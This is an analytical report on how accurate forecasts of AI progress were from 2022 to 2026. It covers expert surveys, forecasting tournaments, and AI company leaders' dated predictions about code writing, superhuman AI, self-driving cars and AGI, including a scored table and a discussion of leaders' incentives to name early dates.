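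When the contest opened, the best score on MATH was 6.9%. The forecasters expected 21% in 2023, 31% in 2024 and 52% in 2025, and Steinhardt was surprised that these forecasts were so high. On 30 June 2022, the day of the first deadline, Google published Minerva, a language model with extra training on mathematical text, which scored 50.3%. If Google had published it a day later, the record at the deadline would have been about 7% and the forecasters would have looked slightly too optimistic for 2022, but their later forecasts would still have been far too low. The record was 69.6% in June 2023, and Barnett's Metaculus question *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (2021) resolved at 94.8% at the start of 2025.

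The prizes were small, with an average payout of about $80 per benchmark, so perhaps the forecasters didn't try very hard. But Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 for a forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a strong record and an interest in AI. For 2026, the group gave only about a one in four chance of a score above Minerva's.

Steinhardt then published his own forecasts in July 2022 and scored them a year later in *AI Forecasting* (2023). Both results fell well within his range, with the MATH score at his 41st percentile (he had given a 41% chance to a score that low or lower) and the MMLU score at his 66th. The Metaculus forecast was slightly better. Hypermind again missed badly on MMLU, with a median of 72.5% in July 2022 against a result of 86.4%. Steinhardt had said at the time that this median was too low, because combining two published techniques should already give about 74%.

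He also thought researchers did better when they wrote down probabilities for a contest than when they had chatted to him about the subject a year earlier. This may be partly because only confident people enter such contests, but he guessed that the extra effort helped. If so, company leaders' remarks in interviews may be a poor guide to what they would say after an afternoon's work. Sarma and colleagues describe machine-learning researchers as better calibrated by the second year. But no group of researchers had registered forecasts in the first year, so we can't really measure the improvement, and Steinhardt's own success rests on only two questions.

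An analysis of 64 AI questions from July 2021 found weak and inconclusive signs that outsiders had erred in the opposite direction, expecting progress to be too fast. It is mentioned in a review of Metaculus's record hosted by Open Philanthropy. Metaculus later found that its AI forecasts clearly beat naive baselines. It rejected a claim that its answers to yes-or-no questions were near chance, arguing that their Brier score of 0.207 was better than the 0.25 of a coin flip. That advantage is real but not large. Alexander reports a comparison in which the site's forecasts improved on a simple formula by less on AI questions than on its questions overall.

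### The surveys of 2022 and 2023

Just before the first large language models, AI researchers were if anything predicting later dates for HLMI. *Forecasting AI Progress* describes a 2019 survey of people who had also answered one in 2016. Their combined forecast for a 50% chance of HLMI moved from 2062 to 2076. The group was small and the change was not statistically significant, but the results give no sign that researchers expected faster progress towards HLMI.

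Grace's team repeated its full survey in the summer of 2022, with about 740 respondents. The median forecast for HLMI was 2060, only one year earlier than the 2016 survey's median. The 2022 respondents did much worse on the narrower milestones than the 2016 respondents had. By Alexander's count in 2023, nine milestones had been reached earlier than the 2022 median forecast and none later. Respondents had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of coming so early.

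Some of the nine milestones had already happened when the survey went out. Grace kept the old questions so that she could compare the answers with those from 2016. An AI called Pluribus had beaten top poker players in 2019, but the median respondent did not expect AI to play well enough to win the World Series of Poker until 2027. Respondents also did not expect AI to sort unfamiliar objects into classes or write a simple sorting program until 2025, though it had done both in 2021.

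Respondents may have imagined a harder task because they assumed nobody would ask about something already done. ChatGPT is a fairer test because it came out about three months after the survey. According to the judges Alexander cites, it met five more milestones, which respondents had expected to take between four and ten years. Respondents were hardly better at predicting the order in which AI would do the tasks, with a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between the predicted and actual order.

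Alexander suspects that many respondents turned a feeling of difficulty into a number of years, and would give much the same number whenever they were asked. A forecast of "about six years" for an event that comes in 2022 will look prescient if made in 2016 and foolish if made in 2022. Over the six years between the surveys, the predicted date for the median milestone moved three years later, or half a year for each year that passed. Few people answered both surveys, so this measures the shift in the group's forecasts, not in any individual's.

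The next survey took place in autumn 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Grace and colleagues had 2,778 respondents, and the median year for HLMI was 2047. This was 13 years earlier than the median in the survey a year before, which had moved by only one year in the previous six. The year for a 10% chance of HLMI moved from 2029 to 2027, and the median for the full automation of labour moved from 2164 to 2116. The researchers had widened the survey from two publication venues to six, but this did not noticeably affect the answers.

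Respondents seem to have shortened near and distant forecasts in roughly the same proportion. The date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023. Since a year had also passed, the wait fell from 38 years to 24, or by 37%. The dates for 32 narrower tasks moved earlier by an average of only one year, and 11 of them moved later, but most of these tasks were only a few years away to begin with. For a task that was five years off in 2022, a date one year earlier meant a wait of three years in 2023, a fall of 40%.

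They did so after the models that changed their minds were available to everyone, so they were reacting to a breakthrough rather than predicting it. Even then, some of their dates were probably much too late. They expected AI to take 27 years, until 2050, to solve a long-standing mathematical problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. If mathematicians accept the 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis and count it as the AI's work, that forecast was 24 years too late.

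### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The most careful comparison of forecasters in this period is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it from June to October 2022 with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. The organisers wanted to know whether the two groups could persuade each other, and whether people who forecast well over a few years held different views about the far future.

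*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed the questions in teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. The organisers then merged each superforecaster team with an expert team, and everyone debated the questions again before submitting new individual forecasts. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on this. The organisers paid them for accuracy where they could. On questions that nobody could settle for decades, they rewarded people for predicting other participants' answers.

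By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The institute reports the results in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* The probabilities that both groups gave to four actual outcomes show that they had underestimated AI progress.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
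| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The olympiad is the leading mathematics contest for school pupils. In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that a model had solved five of its six problems, enough for a gold medal. The Brier scores for this question are

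superforecasters: (0.023 − 1)² = 0.955

domain experts: (0.086 − 1)² = 0.835

Both scores are close to 1, the worst possible. They differ little, even though the experts had thought the result nearly four times as likely as the superforecasters did, because the Brier score is not very sensitive to such differences when both forecasts are near zero. If no AI had reached gold level, the superforecasters would have scored slightly better, with 0.0005 against the experts' 0.007.

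Two people who had thought about AI for many years also gave low probabilities. In early 2022 Paul Christiano, who had led research on making language models safe at OpenAI, gave an 8% chance that an AI would win an olympiad gold by the end of 2025. Eliezer Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. Their Brier scores would be about 0.85 and 0.71. Despite his experience inside a leading lab, Christiano gave almost the same forecast as the tournament's experts, although they made theirs later and could take Minerva into account.

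Not everyone took Minerva's result into account. In the first stage, the superforecasters gave only a 5% chance that the best MATH score in 2024 would be above 55%, although Minerva had already reached 50.3%. Some of them may have run out of time, but the experts were more likely to know about the result. Part of the experts' advantage therefore came from following published research, which a superforecaster could also have done.

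All four AI outcomes depended on how quickly language models improved, so they are not independent evidence. A forecaster who misjudged that pace would tend to get all four wrong.

Across all the subjects, superforecasters were about as accurate as experts answering questions in their own fields. The gap between the most and least accurate of these groups was 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Educated members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

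The climate questions help explain why experts did better on AI but not overall. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. In both subjects the experts expected technology to advance faster than the superforecasters did, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology. Perhaps people who work on a technology tend to expect a lot from it, and in AI this happened to bring them closer to the truth. In that case, the AI experts' better results would be weaker evidence that they knew more.

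Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting that nothing would change and the other that current trends would continue. The group's median forecast was more accurate by about one standard deviation, but it did not clearly beat extrapolating current trends. The rules did well partly because many of the questions concerned rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. Neither rule would have predicted Minerva's MATH score from the scores available in early 2022.

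Forecasters' accuracy on the resolved questions was almost uncorrelated with their views on long-term risks, so the tournament gives little guidance on whose long-term forecasts to trust. On a question that resolves in 2030, the superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say AGI exists, and the experts gave 9%.

### How far inside knowledge helped

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. While tournament participants were debating how well AI would do on MMLU, OpenAI already had a model that could score about 86%. One participant in both the tournament and Steinhardt's contest commented on Steinhardt's results that he had stayed out of the MMLU question because he had known GPT-4's score for many months. Another reader replied that he should have forecast anyway to make the market more accurate, and a third objected that people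 with confidential information have a duty to keep it secret. Forecasting sites can't benefit from what insiders know when those insiders choose not to forecast.

Insiders therefore had a large advantage on this question for about seven months, but the question concerned a model that already existed. Scaling laws let a lab forecast somewhat further ahead, to models it had the money and chips to build. They helped much less in predicting which abilities those models would have, and not at all in predicting what level of loss would amount to AGI. A company leader's forecast of next year's model therefore deserves much more trust than their forecast of when AGI will arrive.

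Most outsiders expected too little from language models. Their misses on MATH, in the 2022 survey and in the tournament all came from the same few years and largely the same cause, so they are weak grounds for moving every outsider's date earlier. The founders of AI, and perhaps Metaculus users before 2021, had instead expected advances too early.

### Hinton and Bengio change their dates

In 2023, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio both moved their forecasts to much earlier dates. Hinton told CBS in March that until recently he had expected general-purpose AI in 20 to 50 years, but now thought it might take 20 years or less. In May he told the *New York Times* that he had thought AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or even further. Within days he gave a new forecast of 5 to 20 years, "without much confidence". His two accounts of his old view differ, so it is hard to calculate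 how far his forecast moved, but the change was at least a decade on either account.

Bengio told a US Senate subcommittee in July 2023 that researchers had thought human-level AI was decades or even centuries away, but that he and Hinton now thought it could come within a few years or a couple of decades. That summer he also gave 5 to 20 years as his own range for superhuman AI, and was much more confident in it than Hinton was. Both ranges run from 2028 to 2043, so they are still open.

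Hinton and Bengio revised their AGI timelines within months of each other, after ChatGPT came out, and arrived at the same range. Hinton could see some of Google's language models before the public did, while Bengio worked at a university. If inside access were enough to predict when AGI will arrive, Hinton should have changed his mind well before Bengio.

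## 2023 to 2025: company leaders' forecasts whose deadlines have passed

While Hinton and Bengio were making forecasts that ran to 2043, the heads of AI labs were naming dates only months or a few years away. Many of those dates have now passed.

### Fifteen forecasts

The forecasts that people remember best are often the worst ones, so a fair record needs a rule for what to include. Each forecast in the table below meets four conditions:

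- A company leader made it in a post, talk or interview, or an AI lab published it in its own name.
- It is about what AI systems can do or how people use them.
- A reader can judge it without first deciding what counts as AGI.
- The deadline passed, or the event happened, between January 2023 and the end of November 2026.

If a speaker gave a range, the deadline is the end of the range. For example, Dario Amodei told Patel in *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO)* in August 2023 that in two or three years a person might talk to an AI for an hour and find it much like a generally well-educated human, so his deadline was August 2026. Claims with "may" or "might" count as forecasts that the event was more likely than not, which is harsh on careful speakers. An error of 0 means that the forecast held.

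| Speaker, date and setting | Claim | Deadline | Outcome | Verdict | Error in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yann LeCun (Meta), January 2022, podcast | A model trained on text would never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table | Never | Language models answered such questions by March 2023 | Wrong | No date given |
| Dario Amodei (Anthropic), July 2023, US Senate | AI might make large-scale biological attacks possible in two to three years | July 2026 | Anthropic could not rule this risk out in 2025, but nobody has shown it directly | Unsettled | – |
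| Amodei, August 2023, podcast | AI could pass for a well-educated person in an hour's conversation | August 2026 | His interviewer judged in early 2026 that it had happened | Right | 0 |
| Elon Musk (xAI), March 2024, post | AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025 | December 2025 | It was not | Wrong | At least 11 |
| LeCun, March 2024, reply to Musk | It would not | December 2025 | It was not | Right | 0 |
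| Sam Altman (OpenAI), January 2025, blog | AI agents might join the workforce and materially change companies' output | December 2025 | Coding agents did so at some software companies | Partly right | – |
| Mark Zuckerberg (Meta), January 2025, podcast | AI would probably be able to work as a mid-level engineer | December 2025 | Roughly true by May 2026 | Wrong | About 5 |
| Demis Hassabis (Google DeepMind), January 2025, Davos | His drug company would have AI-designed drugs in clinical trials | December 2025 | No trial had begun by January 2026 | Wrong | At least 1 |
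| Altman, February 2025, talk in Tokyo | An OpenAI model might become the best competitive programmer | December 2025 | An OpenAI system outscored every human team on the problems of a world final in September 2025 | Right | 0 |
| Amodei, March 2025, talk | AI would write 90% of code in three to six months | September 2025 | About half of Anthropic's merged code in October 2025 | Wrong | At least 4 |
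| Amodei, same talk | AI might write essentially all code in 12 months | March 2026 | Over 80% of Anthropic's merged code in May 2026 | Wrong | At least 2 |
| Amodei, same talk | Anthropic's models might reach its third safety level in 2025 | December 2025 | Anthropic applied that level's safeguards in May 2025 | Right | 0 |
| Zuckerberg, April 2025, podcast | AI would write most of the code for Meta's AI projects in 12 to 18 months | October 2026 | Meta's targets for 2026 fit the claim, but a target is not a result | Unsettled | – |
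| Musk, July 2025, earnings call | Tesla would probably offer driverless rides to half of the US population | December 2025 | Rides in two areas, with Tesla staff in the cars | Wrong | At least 1 |
| OpenAI, November 2025, post | AI would be able to make very small discoveries in 2026 | December 2026 | AI had produced new mathematical proofs by November 2026 | Right | 0 |

Five of the fifteen forecasts were right, one was partly right, seven were wrong and two are unsettled. The sample is neither complete nor random, because leaders give many interviews and journalists repeat the striking claims. It also slightly favours the forecasters, because a forecast for the end of December 2026 can already count as right, as OpenAI's does, but cannot yet count as wrong.

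Several verdicts are debatable, including the one on Zuckerberg's forecast, because he did not define a mid-level engineer. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its Claude models succeeded at 76% of its staff's most open-ended coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. The rate was therefore about 26% in November 2025, which is lower than one would expect of a mid-level engineer. Many Anthropic staff also thought that Claude's code was worse than their own in late 2025 and about as good by May. Both findings suggest that Zuckerberg's forecast was about five months too early, though another Claude model judged which tasks had succeeded.

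Anthropic defined the "third safety level" and itself assesses whether a model has reached it. A model reaches it if an unskilled person could, just by following the model's instructions, do weapons work that would otherwise take something like a PhD in virology. Anthropic applied the safeguards because it could not rule out that the model was this capable, but it had not established that it was. Amodei's Senate forecast about biological attacks is unsettled for the same reason. He also told Patel that the chance "could be 50-50", and if so, no outcome would count for or against him.

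Most of the speakers gave no probability. Excluding LeCun's, ten forecasts that AI would reach a given milestone by a given date can be clearly judged, and four were right and six wrong. If every speaker had meant 70%, the right forecasts would score 0.09 each and the wrong ones 0.49 each, for an average Brier score of 0.33, which is worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time. If they had all meant 40%, the average would be 0.24. Ten forecasts, three of them from one talk, can't establish how accurate these leaders are, but they are a reason to read "will" in an interview as closer to "might".

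### Who writes 90% of the code?

Amodei's forecast about code is the most disputed of the fifteen because people disagree about which code he meant. Answering a question about jobs on 10 March 2025, he said that "in three to six months" AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code", and that in twelve months it might be writing essentially all of it (Council on Foreign Relations, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, 2025). He said programmers would still decide what a program was for, how to design it and whether the design was secure.

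Amodei's forecast could refer to Anthropic's code, new code at leading software companies, or all the code anyone writes. Fortune (2025) reported it as 90% of "all the code produced", which seems the natural reading of a remark about programming in general. But Amodei later defended the forecast by pointing to Anthropic and some of its customers.

In October 2025, a month after the deadline, he told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that the forecast was "absolutely true" within Anthropic. When Benioff asked whether he meant all of Anthropic's code, he said it was true on many teams, but not uniformly. Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, disputes this in *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, which draws on public statements and private conversations with Anthropic staff. Redwood concluded that AI wrote about 90% of merged code (code that engineers have accepted into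 a shared codebase) on a minority of teams, and more like 50% across the company. The share would be closer to 90% if it included single-use scripts, but Redwood doubts that many people understood the forecast that way.

Later figures also depend on what their publishers count. Anthropic counts lines merged into production that it can trace to Claude. It considers this count conservative because its tracing has gaps and some of the remaining lines come from other automatic tools. It says its leaders' estimates of 90% or more include scripts and experimental code. Pichai (2026), in *Cloud Next ‘26*, counts new Google code that AI generated and engineers approved, while Fortune (2024) reports Google's starting figure. Fortune (2026) reports figures from an Anthropic spokesperson, Microsoft's chief executive and a study in the journal *Science*. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its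 New Code* (2026) describes a survey in which Sonar, a company that sells tools for checking code, questioned 1,149 people who write software or manage those who do.

| Code counted | Date | AI's share |
|---|---|---|
| New code at Google | October 2024 | Over 25% |
| New code at Google | Autumn 2025 | 50% |
| New code at Google | April 2026 | 75% |
| Code at Microsoft | April 2025 | About 30% |
| Merged code at Anthropic, Redwood's estimate | October 2025 | About 50% |
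| Code at Anthropic, spokesperson's estimate | January 2026 | 70–90% |
| Merged code at Anthropic | May 2026 | Over 80% |
| Python functions on GitHub, United States | Published January 2026 | About 29% |
| Code that Sonar's respondents contributed, including code AI "significantly assisted" | 2025 | 42% |

Amodei's forecast was therefore wrong at its September 2025 deadline unless the count includes throwaway scripts. It was off by months for code at Anthropic and by much more for all code, though EconoTimes notes that nobody has measured AI's share of code across the whole industry.

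His forecast of three to six months suggests a median of about four and a half. Anthropic was probably still short of 90% in January 2026, more than ten months after the talk, so the event took over twice as long as he expected, even at the company he runs. But Claude had written only a low single-digit percentage of Anthropic's merged code before February 2025, so a forecast of little change would have been further from the truth.

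Redwood interprets Amodei's forecast as about a 65% chance of success within six months, which gives a Brier score of 0.42. It guesses that its own forecast would have beaten his by a little over one bit, which means giving slightly more than twice as much probability to what happened. Amodei's implied chance of failure was 35%, so Redwood's would have needed to be just above 70%. Redwood had expected his forecast to fail but had not published a number.

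In a second interview, *Dario Amodei*, in early 2026, Patel asked Amodei how much more productive AI had made engineers, as opposed to how many lines it wrote. Amodei brought up the prediction himself. He said that it had come true "at least at some places" but was a very weak test, and that people had misunderstood him to mean that companies would need 90% fewer engineers. He described a series of increasingly hard milestones: AI writes 90% of the lines, then all of them, then does 90% of an engineer's whole job, including testing and setting up computers, and then does all of today's tasks. He said that demand for engineers might fall by 90% only after that.

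The first milestone is weak partly because engineers do more than write code. Suppose an engineer spends 40% of the working day writing code, and AI takes over 90% of that. The remaining work takes 0.6 + 0.04 = 0.64 of the original time, so the engineer gets through it about 1.6 times as fast. AI also makes it easy to produce code that nobody would have bothered to write, which increases AI's share of the code without adding much value. For reasons like these, Redwood guessed that engineers at a company where AI wrote 90% of the code would be less than twice as productive.

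Anthropic's own estimates of how much AI speeds up its work vary widely. In early 2026 Amodei put the total speed-up from coding models at perhaps 15–20%, up from 5% six months before. In March the median respondent in a poll of 130 of the company's research staff said AI let them produce about four times as much, though Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower. By the second quarter its typical engineer was merging eight times as much code a day as in 2024, but Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

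In October 2026 Pichai called Google's 75% figure "meaningless" because AI now influences every part of the code, according to Hindustan Times' *Sundar Pichai says AI now influences almost all code at Google*. Mint's *Why Google CEO Sundar Pichai thinks asking 'how much code AI writes'* reports that he instead cited results from the four weeks after Google launched its Argon model, when engineers submitted 30% more changes and had to reverse about a third fewer. These are better measures of useful work, but four weeks is a short time, and Mint points out that the figures do not show how much of the improvement came from AI.

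### Musk's moving dates

Musk repeated his forecast for 2025 in an April 2024 interview, saying that AI would be smarter than any one human "probably around the end of next year". He reasoned that the amount of AI hardware was growing tenfold every year, if not faster, and that software was improving too. On 31 August 2026 he wrote that AI would be able to do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. Marcus (2026) compares the two statements in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* and argues that Musk had quietly postponed the date by two years.

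The forecast date moved 24 months later over about 29 months, a slip of 0.83 months per month. The event was forecast to be 20 months away in April 2024 and still 16 months away in August 2026. If the date kept slipping at the same rate, the event would be about eight years away from August 2026. Two statements are weak evidence for such a projection, especially as their targets differ. "Anything digital" leaves out physical work, but being superhuman at everything digital may be harder than being smarter than any one person.

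A high slip isn't necessarily a fault in someone who gives the event the same modest chance every year. Musk can't easily use that defence, because in 2025 he said that superintelligence might arrive that year and that, if it didn't, it would come "next year for sure", which means by the end of this month.

His forecasts about cars go back further. In nearly every year from 2015 to 2025, he said that full self-driving was about a year away or would come by the end of the year. In October 2016 he promised that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017, and in April 2019 he expected more than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020. Tesla's robotaxis began carrying paying passengers in Austin in June 2025, with an employee in each car to monitor the driving. Over those ten years, his predicted date moved back by about a year for each year that passed, a slip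 close to 1.

Musk was right that cars would be able to drive themselves. Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020 and later expanded to other cities. But Musk's forecasts of Tesla's progress were wrong year after year, even though he ran the company and had its test results.

### "Never" and "not yet"

In a 2022 interview, LeCun argued that a model trained only on text would never learn that an object resting on a table moves when you push the table, however large the model became. He reasoned that no text explains this because nobody needs to be told. Within about a year, language models were answering the question correctly. The interview may have been in the training data of some of them, but they could also handle variations on the example. Enough text apparently does contain that kind of knowledge, even if no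 single passage states it.

He was more accurate when he had to judge a forecast with a date. In March 2024 he flatly rejected Musk's forecast, arguing that if Musk were right, AI could teach itself to drive in 20 hours, as a 17-year-old can. Gary Marcus also made a correct short-term forecast, predicting that no single system would meet more than four of his and Miles Brundage's ten criteria for AGI by the end of 2025.

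It is easier to be right that something won't happen by next year than that it will never happen, because most large changes do not arrive in any given year. LeCun's successful forecast is therefore weaker evidence of skill than it looks. His mistake about the table is more informative, because it followed from a theory of what language models can learn, and the theory's prediction was wrong. Hanania, in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, observes that people have a long record of saying AI will never do something shortly before it does. Sceptics who accept this can still be right about when AI will have larger effects.

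### Three scorecards

Several websites grade AI forecasts, and company leaders score badly on them. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks what it calls the loudest public predictions. On 4 September 2026 it listed eleven, of which five had been settled, and one of those five had come true.

Only three of the five settled forecasts came from company leaders: Amodei on code, Musk on superhuman AI and Altman on agents. The Ledger marks all three as misses, along with Hinton's forecast about radiologists. It counts the fifth as correct. This was Eliezer Yudkowsky's forecast of an olympiad gold medal by 2025, but he gave it a probability of "at least 16%", so he may have thought it unlikely.

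The grade for Altman's forecast depends heavily on the grader. He wrote that in 2025 we "may see" the first agents join the workforce and materially change the output of companies. At Anthropic, the amount of code each engineer merged per day was flat from 2021 to 2024 and began to rise in 2025, once Claude could both suggest and run code. That rise fits the forecast if it is read as a claim about the first agents, but someone who expected agents to change the output of companies in general would agree with the Ledger.

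jessicata, who publishes a yearly collection of AI predictions on the discussion site LessWrong, graded eleven predictions about 2025. One was correct and one partly correct, and nine were false or probably false. The correct one was Marcus's. jessicata describes the collection as a convenience sample and warns that people who make notable short-range predictions are more likely to expect impressive AI. Only two of the eleven came from company leaders, so the total is mainly a judgement on researchers and enthusiasts. The verdict on Amodei also rests on a choice of measure. jessicata marks his forecast false "in the relevant sense" because the number of lines is not a relevant metric, and a reader replied that it is a fairly natural way to measure an amount of code.

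The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) lists only forecasts that have failed or are still open, so its failure rate among resolved forecasts would be 100% however good the forecasters were. It also lists the "three to eight years" quotation from 1970 as a failed forecast by Marvin Minsky, who denied having said it.

All three scorecards give a forecast that was nearly right much the same mark as one that was far off. In 2024 Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's reasoning models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025, and jessicata marks this false. If mathematicians accept the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Anthropic's Claude helped to produce in November 2026, a rival's model will have helped solve one of these problems 11 months after his deadline. McLau will then have been far closer than the AI researchers whom Grace and colleagues surveyed in 2023,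 who had expected such a result in 2050, yet a list of forecasts that failed in 2025 would include only his. Measuring the error in months, or scoring the stated probability, avoids this problem.

### Direction, speed and spread

Company leaders were mostly right about the direction of progress. AI became much better at conversation, programming and mathematics, as they had predicted and many others had doubted. When they were wrong about speed, they were usually off by months, whereas the field's founders had been off by decades. Much of that difference arises because the leaders' forecasts covered shorter periods and were too recent to be decades late. Relative to the time allowed, Amodei's forecast about code was worse than it looks, and Musk's forecasts about cars were as bad as any from the 1960s.

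Leaders in the table seem to have forecast what a model can do better than how people will use it. The four correct forecasts by people who expected progress were about a conversation, a programming contest, a safety threshold and small discoveries. Of the six that failed, two were about how much code AI would write in practice, and two more depended on getting cars onto public roads or drugs into clinical trials. This grouping is rough, but it fits OpenAI's experience of being able to predict GPT-4's loss but not ChatGPT's popularity.

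Amodei had drawn this distinction in 2023, when he told Patel that a model could sound like an educated person without being able to take over most AI research or change how the economy works. His reasons were that being better than an average person isn't enough for a job that needs the skill of the best experts, and that companies need time to fit even a good enough chatbot into their daily work.

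When Patel returned to the forecast in early 2026, he said that Amodei had been right but that he himself was unsatisfied, because he had expected such a system to automate large parts of office work. The error was more in Patel's expectation than in Amodei's forecast. In 2025 Amodei was still predicting highly capable AI in two or three years, but by then he was describing systems as able as Nobel Prize winners, a much higher bar than passing for an educated person in conversation. Some critics have nonetheless accused him of moving his date back.

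Patel suspected that leaders use slow adoption as an excuse when a model can't do the work. He argued that companies hire people all the time, and that an AI should be easier to take on because it can read all of a company's messages in minutes. He also cited a study in which experienced programmers thought AI had made them faster when it had made them about 20% slower. Amodei replied that large companies adopt tools months later than individual programmers do, because they have to deal with lawyers, security checks and several layers of management. Both are probably partly right, but if leaders can always blame slow adoption, nothing in the wider economy could prove them wrong about capability.

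Anthropic's spending suggests that Amodei takes the problem seriously. The company's revenue had grown about tenfold a year, to an annual rate of around $10 billion at the start of 2026. Two more years at that pace would bring it to $1 trillion by the end of 2027. But data centres take a year or two to build, so Anthropic would have to order computing power in advance. Amodei said that if he bought enough for $1 trillion of revenue and growth came a year late, or was fivefold instead of tenfold, the company would go bankrupt. He was confident that very capable AI was only a few years off, but said the largest revenues might take up to five years more.

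### Do leaders have a reason to name early dates?

The usual explanation for early forecasts is that they pay. The argument has three premises:

1. An early date helps a lab to raise money, recruit staff and win political attention.
2. Leaders let those rewards influence what they say, knowingly or not.
3. A missed date costs them little.

If all three hold, leaders will tend to announce earlier dates than their evidence supports.

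The first premise is hard to dispute. Investors will pay more for a share in something enormous if it is two years away rather than twenty, and researchers are more likely to leave good jobs for it. Governments also give more attention to a change they expect soon. In the talk where he made his forecast about code, Amodei argued that limits on selling advanced chips to China were essential.

Outsiders can't observe motives, so the second premise needs indirect evidence. Redwood sees some in how Amodei handled the 90% forecast after its deadline. He had reason to make the forecast look true and progress look fast, and he called it "absolutely true" before adding the qualification. Redwood was more worried by this than by the forecast, and advised people not to put much trust in his off-the-cuff remarks. It does trust the specific claims in Anthropic's technical documents, because the company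 has more checks on those. Anthropic later explained what its 80% and 90% figures include, which is the sort of statement Redwood had asked for.

Musk's record supports the third premise. Investors kept backing his companies through a decade of missed dates for self-driving cars, so he had little reason to be careful with his forecasts. Marcus offered to bet a million dollars against each of Musk's two forecasts of superhuman AI, and says Musk never replied.

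One reply is that some leaders held their views before they had companies to promote. Shane Legg had settled on his forecast date about nine years before he co-founded DeepMind. Amodei traces his belief in scaling to 2014 to 2017, starting with speech recognition work at the Chinese company Baidu, where larger networks and more data kept improving results. He wrote the idea up in 2017, several years before Anthropic existed.

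This is good evidence that Amodei believes what he says about scaling, but it doesn't explain his dates. In 2017 he believed that AI would keep improving with more computing power and data, and he recalls that in 2019 he still saw at most a 50% chance that this would lead to very powerful AI. That early view didn't imply that AI would write 90% of code by September 2025, and he could have been sincere about scaling but still misstated when he expected this to happen.

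The other reply is that leaders lose credibility when their forecasts fail in public. Amodei told his audience in March 2025 that if progress stopped, people would spend ten years laughing at him. Anthropic may have more to lose than Tesla, because it asks governments and the public to believe its warnings about dangerous AI, and Redwood argues that Anthropic's plan for reducing catastrophic risk depends partly on that trust. But leaders lose credibility only if people remember the forecast and can tell whether it failed. For the "90% of the code" forecast, people could not agree on what to count.

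Forecasters' incentives are a reason to check their forecasts, but they don't show whether the forecasts are true. Not all incentives favour early dates. Leaders who warn that AI may soon help terrorists invite regulation of their own company's product. Sceptics have interests too. LeCun doubted language models while Meta was spending heavily on them, which is evidence that he meant it, but he now runs a company whose value depends partly on his being right.

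Punishing leaders for every missed forecast would probably make matters worse, because they could protect themselves by giving vague dates or none. Redwood said it would make a point of praising chief executives who made meaningful short-term predictions. It wanted forecasts for the next three to twelve months with clear criteria, such as which engineering tasks AI will do without help and how much faster Anthropic's engineers will work.

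## Company leaders' open forecasts and how they have moved, 2025 to 2026

Company leaders' forecasts of AGI are still open, unlike their forecasts about code and cars. Most of the leaders who name a date now expect AGI, or something beyond it, between 2027 and 2029. A few say AGI is already here.

### What each leader expects

In October 2026 Demis Hassabis said he expected AGI within two to three years, down from the three to five he had given earlier in the year. By AGI he means a system with the full cognitive range of the human brain, according to a Wall Street Journal profile published in Mint as *Why AI’s deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically*. Koray Kavukcuoglu replaced him as head of Google DeepMind in August, according to Business Standard's *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*, and Hassabis is now its chair and Alphabet's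 chief scientist.

Hassabis's standard for AGI is high. He has proposed an "Einstein test", which Kanchwala also mentions in *'It's Soon'*, that involves training a system only on what people knew in about 1911 and seeing whether it comes up with general relativity, as Einstein did by 1915. Shane Legg's forecast for 2028 looks similar, but it is for "minimal AGI", and he estimates that full AGI would follow between 2031 and 2034. If Hassabis means roughly what Legg calls full AGI, the two DeepMind founders' forecasts are several years apart.

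Dario Amodei prefers the term "powerful AI" for a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and able to work alone for days or weeks. In his early 2026 interview with Patel, he gave it about a 90% chance of arriving within ten years. He also had a roughly 50-50 hunch that it would take only one to three years. His forecast is unusually informative because most leaders give a date without a probability.

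Sam Altman told a summit in India in February 2026 that early versions of superintelligence might be a couple of years away. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned on 22 November that AI could speed up its own development as soon as 2027, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*. Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI told the Financial Times in February that AI would automate most tasks in office jobs within 12 to 18 months.

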